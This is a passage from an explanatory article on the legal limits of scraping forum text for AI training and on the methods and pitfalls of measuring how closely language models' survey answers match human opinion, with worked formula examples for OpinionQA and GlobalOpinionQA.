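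A claim that scraping breached a site's terms faces two difficulties. First, a bot that reads public pages without an account has not clicked to accept the terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms did not forbid a company from scraping public pages while logged out. Second, federal copyright law can override the contract, as it did in Genius's suit against Google. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup applied the same principle and dismissed X's claims over the scraping of public posts, since X did not own them.

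Reddit has a stronger case against someone who opened an account or used its official data interface, because that person accepted its terms. Those terms forbid training AI models on users' posts without permission from the posts' owners.

In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms on a different basis, mainly the US law against circumventing technical protections. Reddit alleges that the firms got round Google's defences to collect Reddit text from search results. It says it planted a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and that Perplexity's answers contained it within hours. Evading a working barrier is legally much riskier than ignoring robots.txt, and the law has no general exemption for researchers.

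### A university lab and a company use the same posts

In a hypothetical online forum, people argue about noisy neighbours, and anyone can read the posts without an account. The forum's robots.txt disallows AI crawlers and its terms forbid scraping. A university lab in Leiden wants to fine-tune a model on 80,000 of the posts to study whether the model can learn to take both sides of a quarrel into account. A company in Rotterdam wants the same posts for a mediation chatbot that it will sell.

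| | University lab | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Exception that could apply | Research mining (Article 3) | General mining (Article 4) |
| Effect of the robots.txt opt-out | None on the copyright exception | Probably blocks the exception |
| Effect of the ban on scraping | Unenforceable against this mining | May bind the company if it agreed to it |
| Keeping the copies | Allowed securely for research | Only while the mining needs them |
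| Publishing the posts | Needs permission | Needs permission |

The company could argue that the opt-out is invalid because the directive lets copyright owners reserve their rights, and the posts belong to the members rather than the forum. The law on this is unclear, and a company that has seen an explicit refusal would be taking a considerable risk for 80,000 posts. It should ask the forum for a licence and check that the members' agreement lets the forum grant one. The lab cannot solve the problem by giving the company its copies, because it made them for research. The company and the lab must also comply with data protection law, which the mining exceptions do not relax.

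If the two teams were in Ohio, they would both rely on fair use. Teaching a model to weigh arguments is a different purpose from asking strangers for support. This helps both teams, and the lab's non-profit status helps it a little more. The posts are published but often personal and expressive, so the nature of the work may slightly favour the people who wrote them. Both teams copy whole posts. After *Ross*, they should be able to explain why they need these posts rather than, for instance, quarrels written by paid volunteers.

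The market factor depends on what the lab and the company build. Forum members earn nothing from their posts, so neither team takes sales from them. But if the company launches a site where people post complaints about neighbours and get advice, its purpose becomes much closer to the forum's. If the forum also sells training licences and shares the income with its members, the argument about lost licensing income becomes stronger too. The lab has a good case, and the company's is reasonable but less certain.

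Copyright owners can claim statutory damages in the US only if they registered the work in time, and almost nobody registers a forum post. This reduces the financial risk of copying 80,000 posts, for which the minimum damages of $750 per work would come to $60 million. The *Bartz* settlement was large partly because it was limited to registered books. The company in Ohio faces a greater risk from a contract claim if its staff signed up for accounts, or from a circumvention claim if they evaded a block.

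### Openly licensed text and what it costs

A team can avoid most of this uncertainty by using public-domain or openly licensed text. The largest test of this approach so far is *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and forum answers. They accepted only licences that let anyone use the work for any purpose, which ruled out non-commercial and no-derivatives terms. They also left out text written by models trained on unlicensed material.

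To measure how much performance is lost by training only on openly licensed text from the Common Pile, researchers trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model called Comma, one on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power but used plenty of unlicensed text. Comma did well on tests of academic knowledge and coding but worse on common sense, probably because the Common Pile has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies.

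Models trained on far more text performed much better than Comma. Qwen3 8B, which is similar in size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Comma matched Llama models released about two years earlier, so anyone who insisted on open training data in 2025 had to accept the performance of those older models. Most of that gap came from the amount of text and computing power, not the quality of open text, but there may not be enough open text to close it.

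In *SILO Language Models* (2023), Sewon Min and colleagues trained a model only on low-risk text and put riskier text in a separate database that the model retrieves from when it generates text. On kinds of text missing from the low-risk collection, adding the database closed about 90% of the performance gap with a model trained on everything. An owner who objects can have their text deleted from the database without retraining the model. Building the database still requires copying the text, so the method doesn't remove the need for permission.

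Fine-tuning needs much less text than pretraining, so using only openly licensed sources is less limiting. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, publishes its members' posts under a share-alike licence, and votes on the answers can serve as preference data in the same way as Reddit's. But even if all the fine-tuning data is openly licensed, the team will probably be starting from a model that somebody else trained on unlicensed text.

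People who publish their writing under an open licence may still object to how it is used. When Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some members tried to delete or deface their best answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of their accounts. It was entitled to keep the text because the members had granted an irrevocable licence, in many cases years before ChatGPT was released.

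## Computing how closely a model's answers match a population's

Researchers who have the right to use a survey can put its questions to a language model and calculate the model's representativeness score. The arithmetic is simple, but two reasonable formulas can give scores as far apart as 0.77 and 0.37 for the same answers.

### From a survey question to two sets of percentages

For OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's polls. They rewrote questions that referred to earlier ones so that each made sense alone, and dropped those whose wording depended on a respondent's previous answer. Each prompt contains the question, the options labelled A, B, C and so on in Pew's order, and the word "Answer:".

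A model gives every possible next token a probability. The researchers take the probabilities of the option letters, ignore all other tokens and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Providers usually report these probabilities as natural logarithms. Santurkar and colleagues print an example that uses the question about guns that Ruth answered and is set up to steer OpenAI's text-davinci-003 towards the views of Democrats. The log probabilities are −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount" and −13.4 for "not too much". Since e^−0.6 is about 0.55 and e^−0.8 about 0.45, the model gives the first two options about 55% and 45%. Ruth's answer, "not too much", has a probability of between one and two in a million.

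Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) draws 500 responses per question. With that many responses, an estimate of 55% would typically be off by about two percentage points. A third method is to ask the model to state the percentages. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used this method for chat models because the stated percentages matched human answers much better than token probabilities did.

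A stated percentage is the model's forecast of how other people answer, whereas token probabilities and repeated sampling show what the model itself would answer. A model might correctly forecast that 22% of Americans agree with Ruth and still never give her answer. Scores from the two approaches therefore don't belong in one ranking.

The researchers weight the human answers, as in Ruth's poll, which can change the shares considerably. Suppose 100 young and 300 old people answer a poll in a country where the two groups are equally large. If 60% of the young and 20% of the old pick an option, its raw share is 30% but its weighted share is 40%. A model that gave the option 30% would match the raw share exactly but be ten percentage points below the weighted share.

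### Two formulas and one worked question

OpinionQA's score uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one spread of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1, and moving them by two options costs 0.2. For a question with *N* options and a distance of *W*, the score is

1 − *W*/(*N* − 1).

The distance is largest, at *N* − 1, when all the answers have to move from one end of the scale to the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals, which have no place on the scale, and compare them separately. If the last option is a hedge such as "neither", they put it in the middle of the scale.

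Suppose a survey asks how much people trust their town council, with four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and the weighted shares are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. A model always picks the third option, the most common answer. To turn the human answers into the model's, 10% must move two steps, 20% one step and 30% one step. The total distance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the score is 1 − 0.7/3 ≈ 0.77.

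Another model gives each option 25%. When the options are ordered, the distance can be found quickly by adding up the gaps between the human and model running totals. The human totals are 10, 30, 70 and 100%, and the model's are 25, 50, 75 and 100%. The gaps are 15, 20, 5 and 0 points, so the distance is 0.4 and the score is 1 − 0.4/3 = 0.87.

For GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This compares both spreads with their average. If *P* is the human spread, *Q* the model's and *M* the average of the two, the distance is

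√[½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)],

where KL(*P*‖*M*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over the options of *p* × log₂(*p*/*m*). It is zero when two spreads are identical and grows as they diverge.

For the model that always picks the third option, the average of its answers and the people's is 5, 10, 70 and 15%. The divergence from this average is 0.277 for the people and 0.515 for the model. The mean of the two divergences is 0.396, and its square root is the distance, 0.63. The score is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. For the model that spreads its answers evenly, the average is 17.5, 22.5, 32.5 and 27.5%, and the divergences are 0.043 for the people and 0.038 for the model. The distance is 0.20 and the score is 0.80.

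| Model's answers to the council question | OpinionQA's formula | GlobalOpinionQA's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest option | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Evenly spread over all four | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Always the first option | 0.37 | 0.13 |

The even spread scores higher under both formulas. A model that contains no information about public opinion can therefore outscore one that correctly identifies the most popular answer, because most people chose one of the other answers. The order reverses when people largely agree. If 85% chose the third option and 5% chose each of the others, always picking the third would score 0.93 on OpinionQA's formula, and an even spread would score 0.73. A score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without the even spread's score on the same questions.

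The formulas also differ in that OpinionQA's uses the order of the options and the Jensen–Shannon formula ignores it. If everyone surveyed answers "a great deal", OpinionQA's formula gives 0.67 to a model that always says "a fair amount" and 0 to one that always says "not at all". The Jensen–Shannon formula gives both models 0, even though the first is much closer, because neither ever chose what the people chose. Ignoring order is therefore a weakness for scales of agreement. It is an advantage when the options have no natural order, as when a survey asks people to choose the most serious of several global threats, because there is no meaningful distance between two threats.

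The Jensen–Shannon score depends on the base of the logarithm and on whether the square root is taken. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the scores for the first two models would be 0.48 and 0.83. With base 2 but no square root, they would be 0.60 and 0.96. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses base 2 and the square root on GlobalOpinionQA, but warns that its results are not comparable with other evaluations on the dataset because it selects questions and constructs the model's answers differently.

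Averaging the scores over all the questions hides which topics the model gets wrong. A model could match the public closely on food safety and badly on abortion and still get a fairly good average.

### What OpinionQA found

Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of Pew's respondents as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. All nine are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

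OpenAI's models scored lower after training on human feedback. In a rerun with the answer options shuffled, the base model davinci, trained only on internet text, scored 0.804 against the whole population, while text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.682. AI21's models hardly differed, scoring 0.809 before such training and 0.801 after it. Each of the 60 groups matched the whole population better than any of the models did.

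The base model ada scored highest in that rerun, at 0.814, with only 350 million parameters compared with davinci's 175 billion. Suh and colleagues later calculated that an even spread across the answer options differs by 0.178 on average from the answers of 22 groups on OpinionQA, which corresponds to a score of about 0.82. They used only part of the dataset, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ada scored well because it spread its probability almost evenly across the options.

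text-davinci-003 scored low for the opposite reason. It typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, much like the first model in the worked example. Santurkar and colleagues checked this by replacing each political group's spread of answers with its most popular answer. The model's answers were close to these simplified versions of liberal and moderate opinion but matched the real spread poorly. For example, its approval of Joe Biden was above 99%, a level not found among liberals or any other large group. Its score therefore fell partly because its answers became less varied and partly because there was a shift in whose opinions it gave.

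That shift shows up in the group scores. The small base model ada matched moderates best, at 0.822, and very liberal people worst, at 0.791. text-davinci-003 matched liberals best, at 0.721, and very conservative people worst, at 0.661. Santurkar and colleagues also single out people over 65 and widowed people as poorly represented by all nine models, and Ruth belongs to both groups. However, the gaps are small. ada scored 0.800 for people aged 65 and over and 0.828 for those under 30, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.698 and 0.700.

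### Steering a model towards a group

The scores so far measure default representativeness, which is how well a model matches people when the prompt mentions no group. Steerability is how well it matches a group when the prompt names that group. A model can't match both Democrats and Republicans by default on a question that divides them, but it could in principle match either one when the prompt names it.

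Santurkar and colleagues tried three prompts. One showed the model an earlier survey question with "Democrat" as the answer, another gave a short self-description, and the third told the model to answer as if it were a Democrat. For each question they kept the prompt that came closest to the group's real answers, and then averaged:

steerability = average over questions of the best score among the three prompts.

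This favours the model. If the prompts score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on a question, only the 0.80 counts, although a user who doesn't already know what Democrats think can't tell which prompt to choose.

The test covered 22 groups and 500 questions on which they often disagree. With steering, every model except ada generally matched the groups better, but the improvement was similar for most groups, so a model usually continued to match the same groups better than others. After steering, davinci scored 0.863 for Protestants and 0.807 for atheists.

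### Whether a model sides with the same group throughout

A model that resembles liberals on average may resemble conservatives on some subjects. To measure this, Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 topics and found which group each model matched best overall. Consistency is the share of topics on which that group is also the best match. If a model is closest to liberals overall and on 14 of the 23 topics, its consistency is 14/23, or 0.61.

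Averaged over traits such as religion, income and ideology, the nine models scored between 0.39 and 0.62. Even text-davinci-003, which was liberal on most subjects, came closest to conservatives on religion. A low score is not necessarily a fault, since people also hold views that don't all fit one party. The measure also treats a narrow lead the same as a large one. The scores of text-davinci-003 for the richest and poorest income groups differed by only 0.016 overall, so its answers to a few questions could change which of the two it matched better on a topic.

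### GlobalOpinionQA and the limits of naming a country

Durmus and colleagues asked a single Anthropic model 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's surveys inside and outside the United States and 353 from the World Values Survey. The model was trained on human feedback and a written set of principles. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Varying the amount of feedback training had little effect on which countries its answers matched.

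The model's answers were also far more concentrated on one option than people's were. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of respondents in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it.

The researchers then added a phrase asking how someone from a particular country would answer, and tried this for six countries. On average, the model's answers moved towards those of the country named, but on some questions they overshot badly. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt mentioned Russia, with a written explanation about traditional values and Orthodox Christianity. The average score for Russia can therefore rise even when some answers caricature Russians.

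Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish worked less well. The model's answers in Russian remained closer to American and Canadian opinion than to Russian opinion. On whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, the model's answer in Turkish favoured free speech, while 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to prevent such statements. The model gave the majority's answer when asked in English what someone from Turkey would say.

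### Newer models

As in OpinionQA, models from 2024 and 2025 matched people's answers less closely after being trained to follow instructions. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested three families of openly available models, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, before and after their developers gave them this training. They used GlobalOpinionQA questions and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance and is lower when answers match more closely. The divergence rose from 0.094 to 0.270 for Gemma, from 0.088 to 0.274 for Qwen and from 0.108 to 0.163 for Llama.

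Instruction training also made the models harder to steer with examples, such as a person's answers to earlier questions. It significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. Sorensen and colleagues largely avoided both losses by training the base models on tasks with many valid answers, including series of answers from the same person, so the losses come from the usual way of training chatbots rather than from further training in general. Across seven datasets and the three model families, the resulting models matched the target spreads better than the base models in ten comparisons, equally well in ten and worse in one.

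*SimBench* deals with the problem of the even spread directly. Its 20 datasets include OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and its score is

100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ even spread's distance from people).

Distance here means the share of answers that would have to change, regardless of how far they move. A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread of answers scores 0. On the council question, an even spread is 20% away from the public and a model that always picks the most common answer is 60% away, so that model would score −200. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the even spread's average distance across the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down on questions where people split evenly.

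Of the 45 models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. Most scored under 20, and ten scored below 0, which is worse than assuming that every option was equally popular. Claude scored slightly lower, 39.5, when it could reason at length before answering. Several generations of models have followed, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the best current ones do. The zero point is still the score's most useful feature, and anyone publishing an OpinionQA score could easily report beside it the score for an even spread across the options.

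Hu and colleagues also found that large chat models did better than their base versions, which seems to contradict Sorensen and colleagues. The results differ partly because Hu and colleagues asked chat models to state percentages but read token probabilities from base models, whereas Sorensen and colleagues read probabilities from both. A chat model may accurately estimate how opinion divides even though its own answers don't divide in the same way.

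The benefit of instruction training also depended on how much people disagreed about the question. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0, where everyone gives the same answer, to 1, where all options are equally popular. In 13 pairs of models, instruction training improved the score by up to 40 points where people agreed, made no difference at a disagreement of about 0.8, and lowered the score above that. The council question would have a disagreement of 0.92, which is in the range where instruction training lowers the score.

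Steering models to predict a specific group's answers remains difficult. Five of the best models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower on this task than when predicting the whole population's answers. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are (9.9 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1.2 points). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so these losses are probably close to the worst case. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) likewise reports that describing a group in the prompt improves predictions for some groups and worsens them for others.

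Researchers who want to simulate individual respondents face a further conflict. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), which compared Claude, GPT and Gemini models, found that prompt changes that make simulated people agree more often with the real ones can make the overall spread of answers less accurate. On the council question, a model that gives everyone the most common answer matches 40% of people but gets the spread badly wrong. If a model instead assigns answers at random in the correct proportions, the spread is perfect but only 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 30% of people are matched. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) describes this second kind of failure in its title.

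### SubPOP and training for the score

If ordinary training lowers the score, an obvious remedy is to train on the survey answers. Suh and colleagues did this with SubPOP, which contains 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its distribution of answers. They trained on 3,229 questions from Pew's panel and tested on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. They also tested on OpinionQA, whose polls they had left out of the training data.

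For each question, the prompt names one of 22 groups and the training reduces KL(*P*‖*Q*), where *P* is the group's real distribution of answers and *Q* is the model's. The penalty is large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. On the council question, a model that spread its probability evenly would incur a penalty of 0.15, while one that always picked the most common answer would incur an infinite penalty. The training therefore discourages the overconfidence that hurt text-davinci-003's results.

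Suh and colleagues report that this reduced the Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA by 32 to 46% compared with the best earlier methods, although the averages they print for their four models give reductions of 32 to 40%. Llama 3 70B had the lowest distance, which fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Spreading responses evenly across the answer options gives a distance of 0.178 from the groups' answers, and fresh samples drawn from the same respondents differ by about 0.031 by chance. If 0.178 counts as no improvement and 0.031 as the most possible, the model went from about a quarter of the possible improvement to more than half.

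The models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. They improved by similar amounts on the General Social Survey and on groups missing from the training data. For people aged 65 and over, one of these groups, the distance for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.195 to 0.115. The researchers also deliberately gave the model the wrong group. Its predictions for one level of education fitted people with a similar education better than people with a very different one. Real answers show the same pattern, but the untrained model's predictions did not. More data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced about three-quarters of the gain, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance for one model to 0.07.

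These scores are good evidence that a trained model can forecast answers to new poll questions when the prompt names a group. Suh and colleagues did not train or test the model for the opinions it would express to a user who mentions no group, so the scores are not evidence about those opinions.

A developer could also train a chatbot on polls until its default answers matched the public's. Its score would then show that this training had worked on similar questions, but would no longer reflect the rest of the chatbot's training. If most of the people who rated its answers had been young graduates, training on polls would hide their influence on its survey answers, though that influence might still show in long conversations. Santurkar and colleagues had this sort of use in mind when they called OpinionQA a probe and advised against optimising for it indiscriminately.

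The score is even less informative if the test questions were in the training data. Copying Pew's published percentages would earn a perfect score of 1 on OpinionQA. Developers who publish a score should therefore name the polls they trained on, and test on questions that pollsters first asked after the model's training cutoff.

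## Testing whether the score measures what it claims

A model can score well on questions that were not in its training data without reflecting the opinions of any particular people. Its score may depend on the order of the answer options, how researchers asked for an answer, or errors in the poll. Researchers can test for all of these, and most of the tests take few resources.

### Shuffle the options and reword the question

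*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and income. As in OpinionQA, the researchers read the probabilities each model assigned to the option letters. They then repeated each question with the options in different orders, usually every possible order, and averaged the results.

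All the models were biased towards whichever option was labelled A. In one illustration, a model is asked whether a person gave birth in the past year, and it puts about 80% of its probability on A whether A means "yes" or "no". Averaging the two orders gives a nearly even split, although most people answer no.

Base models' answers were close to an even spread across the options on almost every question. Instruction training made the answers more varied, but brought only the largest models' answers clearly closer to the census. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census than to an even spread. GPT-4 did best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

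These figures slightly exaggerate the problem. If 95% of people say no and a model gives that answer a 75% probability, the model is 20 points from the human figure and 25 from an even split, but the study's divergence measure puts it closer to the even split. A model also has no sex or health insurance, so an even spread is a reasonable response to some of these questions.

The results for opinion polls are more worrying. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models scored highest for the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. In OpinionQA's polls, people over 65 have the least evenly spread answers of any age group, and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers of any marital group. Santurkar and colleagues had singled out both groups as poorly represented, but that may only mean that people like Ruth agree with one another more than other Americans do.

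A newer model shows the same pattern. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely the percentages in the output of OLMo 3.1, an open model, matched their residents' answers to the World Values Survey. Mongolia came second because Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly across the options, even though OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

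Nobody seems to have repeated the census test on the newest models, but results from other tasks suggest that order now matters less. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), in which models judge other models' answers, reports order sensitivity of 26.3% for GPT-4.1 and 0.9% for GPT-6 Astra on one set of tasks. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects, but GPT-5 mini shifted by up to 23 percentage points towards the last option. Neither study used opinion polls, and order may matter more on questions with no correct answer.

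Consistent answers are not enough to show that a score measures what it claims, because a model that always picks A is also perfectly consistent. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, models received the same respondent profiles ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost perfectly consistent, and GPT-5.4 mini was less so. Researchers also need to change the wording, since *QSTN* (2025) reports that reversing the options or paraphrasing the question changed answers more than removing the option to refuse did. If they ask a whole questionnaire in one conversation, they should also vary the order of the questions, because *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) shows that a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones.

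People also react to order and wording. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested whether nine models react in similar ways and found that they generally do not. The models also reacted to changes that made no significant difference to people.

### Compare forced choices with free answers and decisions

Pollsters make people pick an option, but chatbot users rarely ask multiple-choice questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements, to test how much this difference matters. The quiz offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice.

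Röttger and colleagues first showed ten models the options without insisting on a choice. Even the most compliant model did not pick one for about a quarter of the statements, and four models never picked one. Of 100 such replies sampled, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Most earlier studies had avoided this problem by demanding an answer. The researchers tried increasingly forceful demands, ending with a threat that the user's grandmother would die, but the two versions of GPT-4 still rarely chose.

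The researchers then tried ten wordings of the prompt on the two models that complied most often, GPT-3.5 and a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts", for example, could reverse an answer. For each model, the results from the two most extreme wordings were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's 2020 chart.

Finally, the researchers asked for free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any statement, which suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed. The free-text prompts still required a clear stance, so those answers were also partly constrained.

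*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choices by arguing that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this, since both models stayed in the quiz's left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. This consistency is good evidence that a model leans left, but it does not justify reporting a score to two decimal places.

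The format of a question can also change which country a model seems to resemble. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the scale, or asked for a number instead of the option's text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

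The same researchers also tested decisions by having GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asking the models which they preferred. When the models had to give reasons first, their average rating shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 for letters contrasting long-term and short-term outlooks, but by only 0.015 for letters contrasting attitudes to hierarchy. Some of these shifts may be improvements, because thinking about a letter first can produce a better judgement. The hiring task is closer to real use than a survey, but it is still staged. A fuller test would compare a model's survey answers with what it writes when users raise the same subjects, in chats those users have agreed to share.

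Leaving out the neutral option can create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also got unequal values when they forced a choice, but GPT-4o chose "no preference" for every pair of countries once they added that option. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o would treat people equally in practice, since a chatbot could decline to rank lives and still favour one country when sorting requests for aid. But a paper that reports the ranking should also report that it disappears when "no preference" is an option.

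### Check which answers go together

Representativeness scores compare one question at a time, so a model can get a perfect score by simulating people whose answers contradict each other. Suppose a poll asks 100 people whether their country should keep the death penalty, and whether courts should be able to sentence the worst murderers to death. Fifty say yes to both, and the other fifty say no to both. A model then simulates 100 people. Fifty want to keep the death penalty but not let courts impose it on the worst murderers, and the other fifty want to abolish it but let courts impose it on them. Both questions still split 50–50, so the model gets a perfect score of 1 on each.

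Asking a model each question separately makes it hard to avoid simulating people who contradict themselves. If researchers combine its 50–50 answers at random, half of the simulated people will do so.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares the correlations between answers to World Values Survey questions in human and simulated data. The researchers steered Phi-3, a small model, towards ten groups, such as Germans, liberals and older people, either with a prompt or by using versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group. The fine-tuned versions did better on the ordinary score, matching the answer totals more closely for all but two groups. Prompting did slightly better on the correlations, with a similarity to the human pattern of 0.63, against 0.59 for fine-tuning. Two random halves of the human sample reached 0.999. The correlations run across the average answers of ten groups,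 though, so they can't show whether individual simulated people are coherent.

Newer models also have trouble reproducing differences between groups. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) tested several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on four World Values Survey questions. They divided respondents into up to 687 groups by country, age, education and other traits. The median score for matching the groups' answers was 0.83, but giving every group the same average answer did as well or better in 157 of 164 tests. The researchers also checked whether the groups that differed most in the survey differed most in the model's answers. The median score was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

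A simple table can also beat a model at predicting individuals' answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (*When Synthetic Users Fail*, 2026) built one that returns the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On US questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at best tied with the table, at 58.9% correct. On the World Values Survey, Claude reached 27.7% and the table 38.8%. Yet when Claude stated percentages, the overall spread of its answers was close to the real one on both surveys.

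Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Da Silva and colleagues mostly found that models understate these differences. The findings conflict partly because of how the differences were measured. If a model gives nearly everyone in a group the same answer, even a small gap between groups accounts for most of the variation. But Chen and colleagues also found gaps two to four times too large, so the choice of questions and models probably matters as well.

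### Separate knowing a poll from answering like the public

A model may state a poll's percentages accurately because its training data included the poll, or because it has learned how opinion usually divides. Either way, its own answers may not match those percentages. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were far from those stated, although it could repeat the stated probability or write out 30 flips in roughly the right proportions.

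The researchers found the same problem with opinions. On average, an even spread was 0.363 away from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. GPT-4 was 0.229 away when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 simulated answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read its token probabilities. Whether it did better than an even spread therefore depended on the method. The researchers call the difference between its results when stating percentages and when writing out answers the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Some of that gap is due to chance, because even 30 answers drawn from the real distribution were 0.115 away from it.

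Meister and colleagues argue that token probabilities underestimate how well models can match a population. This is right for forecasting a poll, but not for learning what a chatbot will tell its users. Liu and colleagues asked three open models to answer as people from particular countries, and on 37% of questions the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to give. Stated percentages are still some evidence about behaviour, since *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that models good at describing a population also tend to be good at simulating it.

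Researchers can rule out recall by testing models on an unpublished survey. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a private experiment from 2010 on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The models reproduced the differences between the experiment's conditions reasonably well, so they could do more than repeat published results. But no model matched the spread of answers on the number of packets bought better than a baseline that ignored the conditions.

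The same approach would work for opinion polls. Researchers could compare a model's error on published questions with its error on similar unpublished questions from the same month. If it did much worse on the unpublished ones, recall would probably explain part of its score. The questions need to come from the same month because opinion may have changed by the time of a newer poll.

### Check the human answers

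A model can also lose points because the poll is wrong. For *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, Mercer and Lau (2023) gave the same questionnaire to six online samples of about 5,000 US adults each. Three panels, including Pew's American Trends Panel, were recruited from randomly chosen addresses. The other three were opt-in samples, whose members came through sources such as adverts and reward sites.

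The researchers compared the answers with government data on 28 topics, such as smoking and employment. The panels were wrong by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For Hispanic adults and people under 30, the opt-in samples were wrong by about 11 points. Many opt-in respondents seem not to have answered seriously. Among Hispanic opt-in respondents, 19% said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the panels.

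Random recruitment doesn't remove every bias. The panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, which suggests that they contain too many politically engaged people. No government records exist for checking the panels' estimates of opinions, so the error in those estimates could be larger or smaller.

On a question with two options, an error of 2.6 percentage points in the human answers can change a model's OpinionQA score by up to 0.026. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect, unless most of the errors are in the same direction. An error of 0.026 would be larger than the gap between text-davinci-003's scores for the richest and poorest Americans.

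Small groups also tend to get lower scores. Suppose a group's true opinion is split 50–50 and a model matches it exactly. Chance error in the sample would reduce the model's expected score to about 0.994 if the poll reached 4,000 members of the group, and to about 0.937 if it reached only 40. A minority can therefore look badly represented just because few of its members took part. Researchers can allow for this by reporting how well two random halves of the group match each other.

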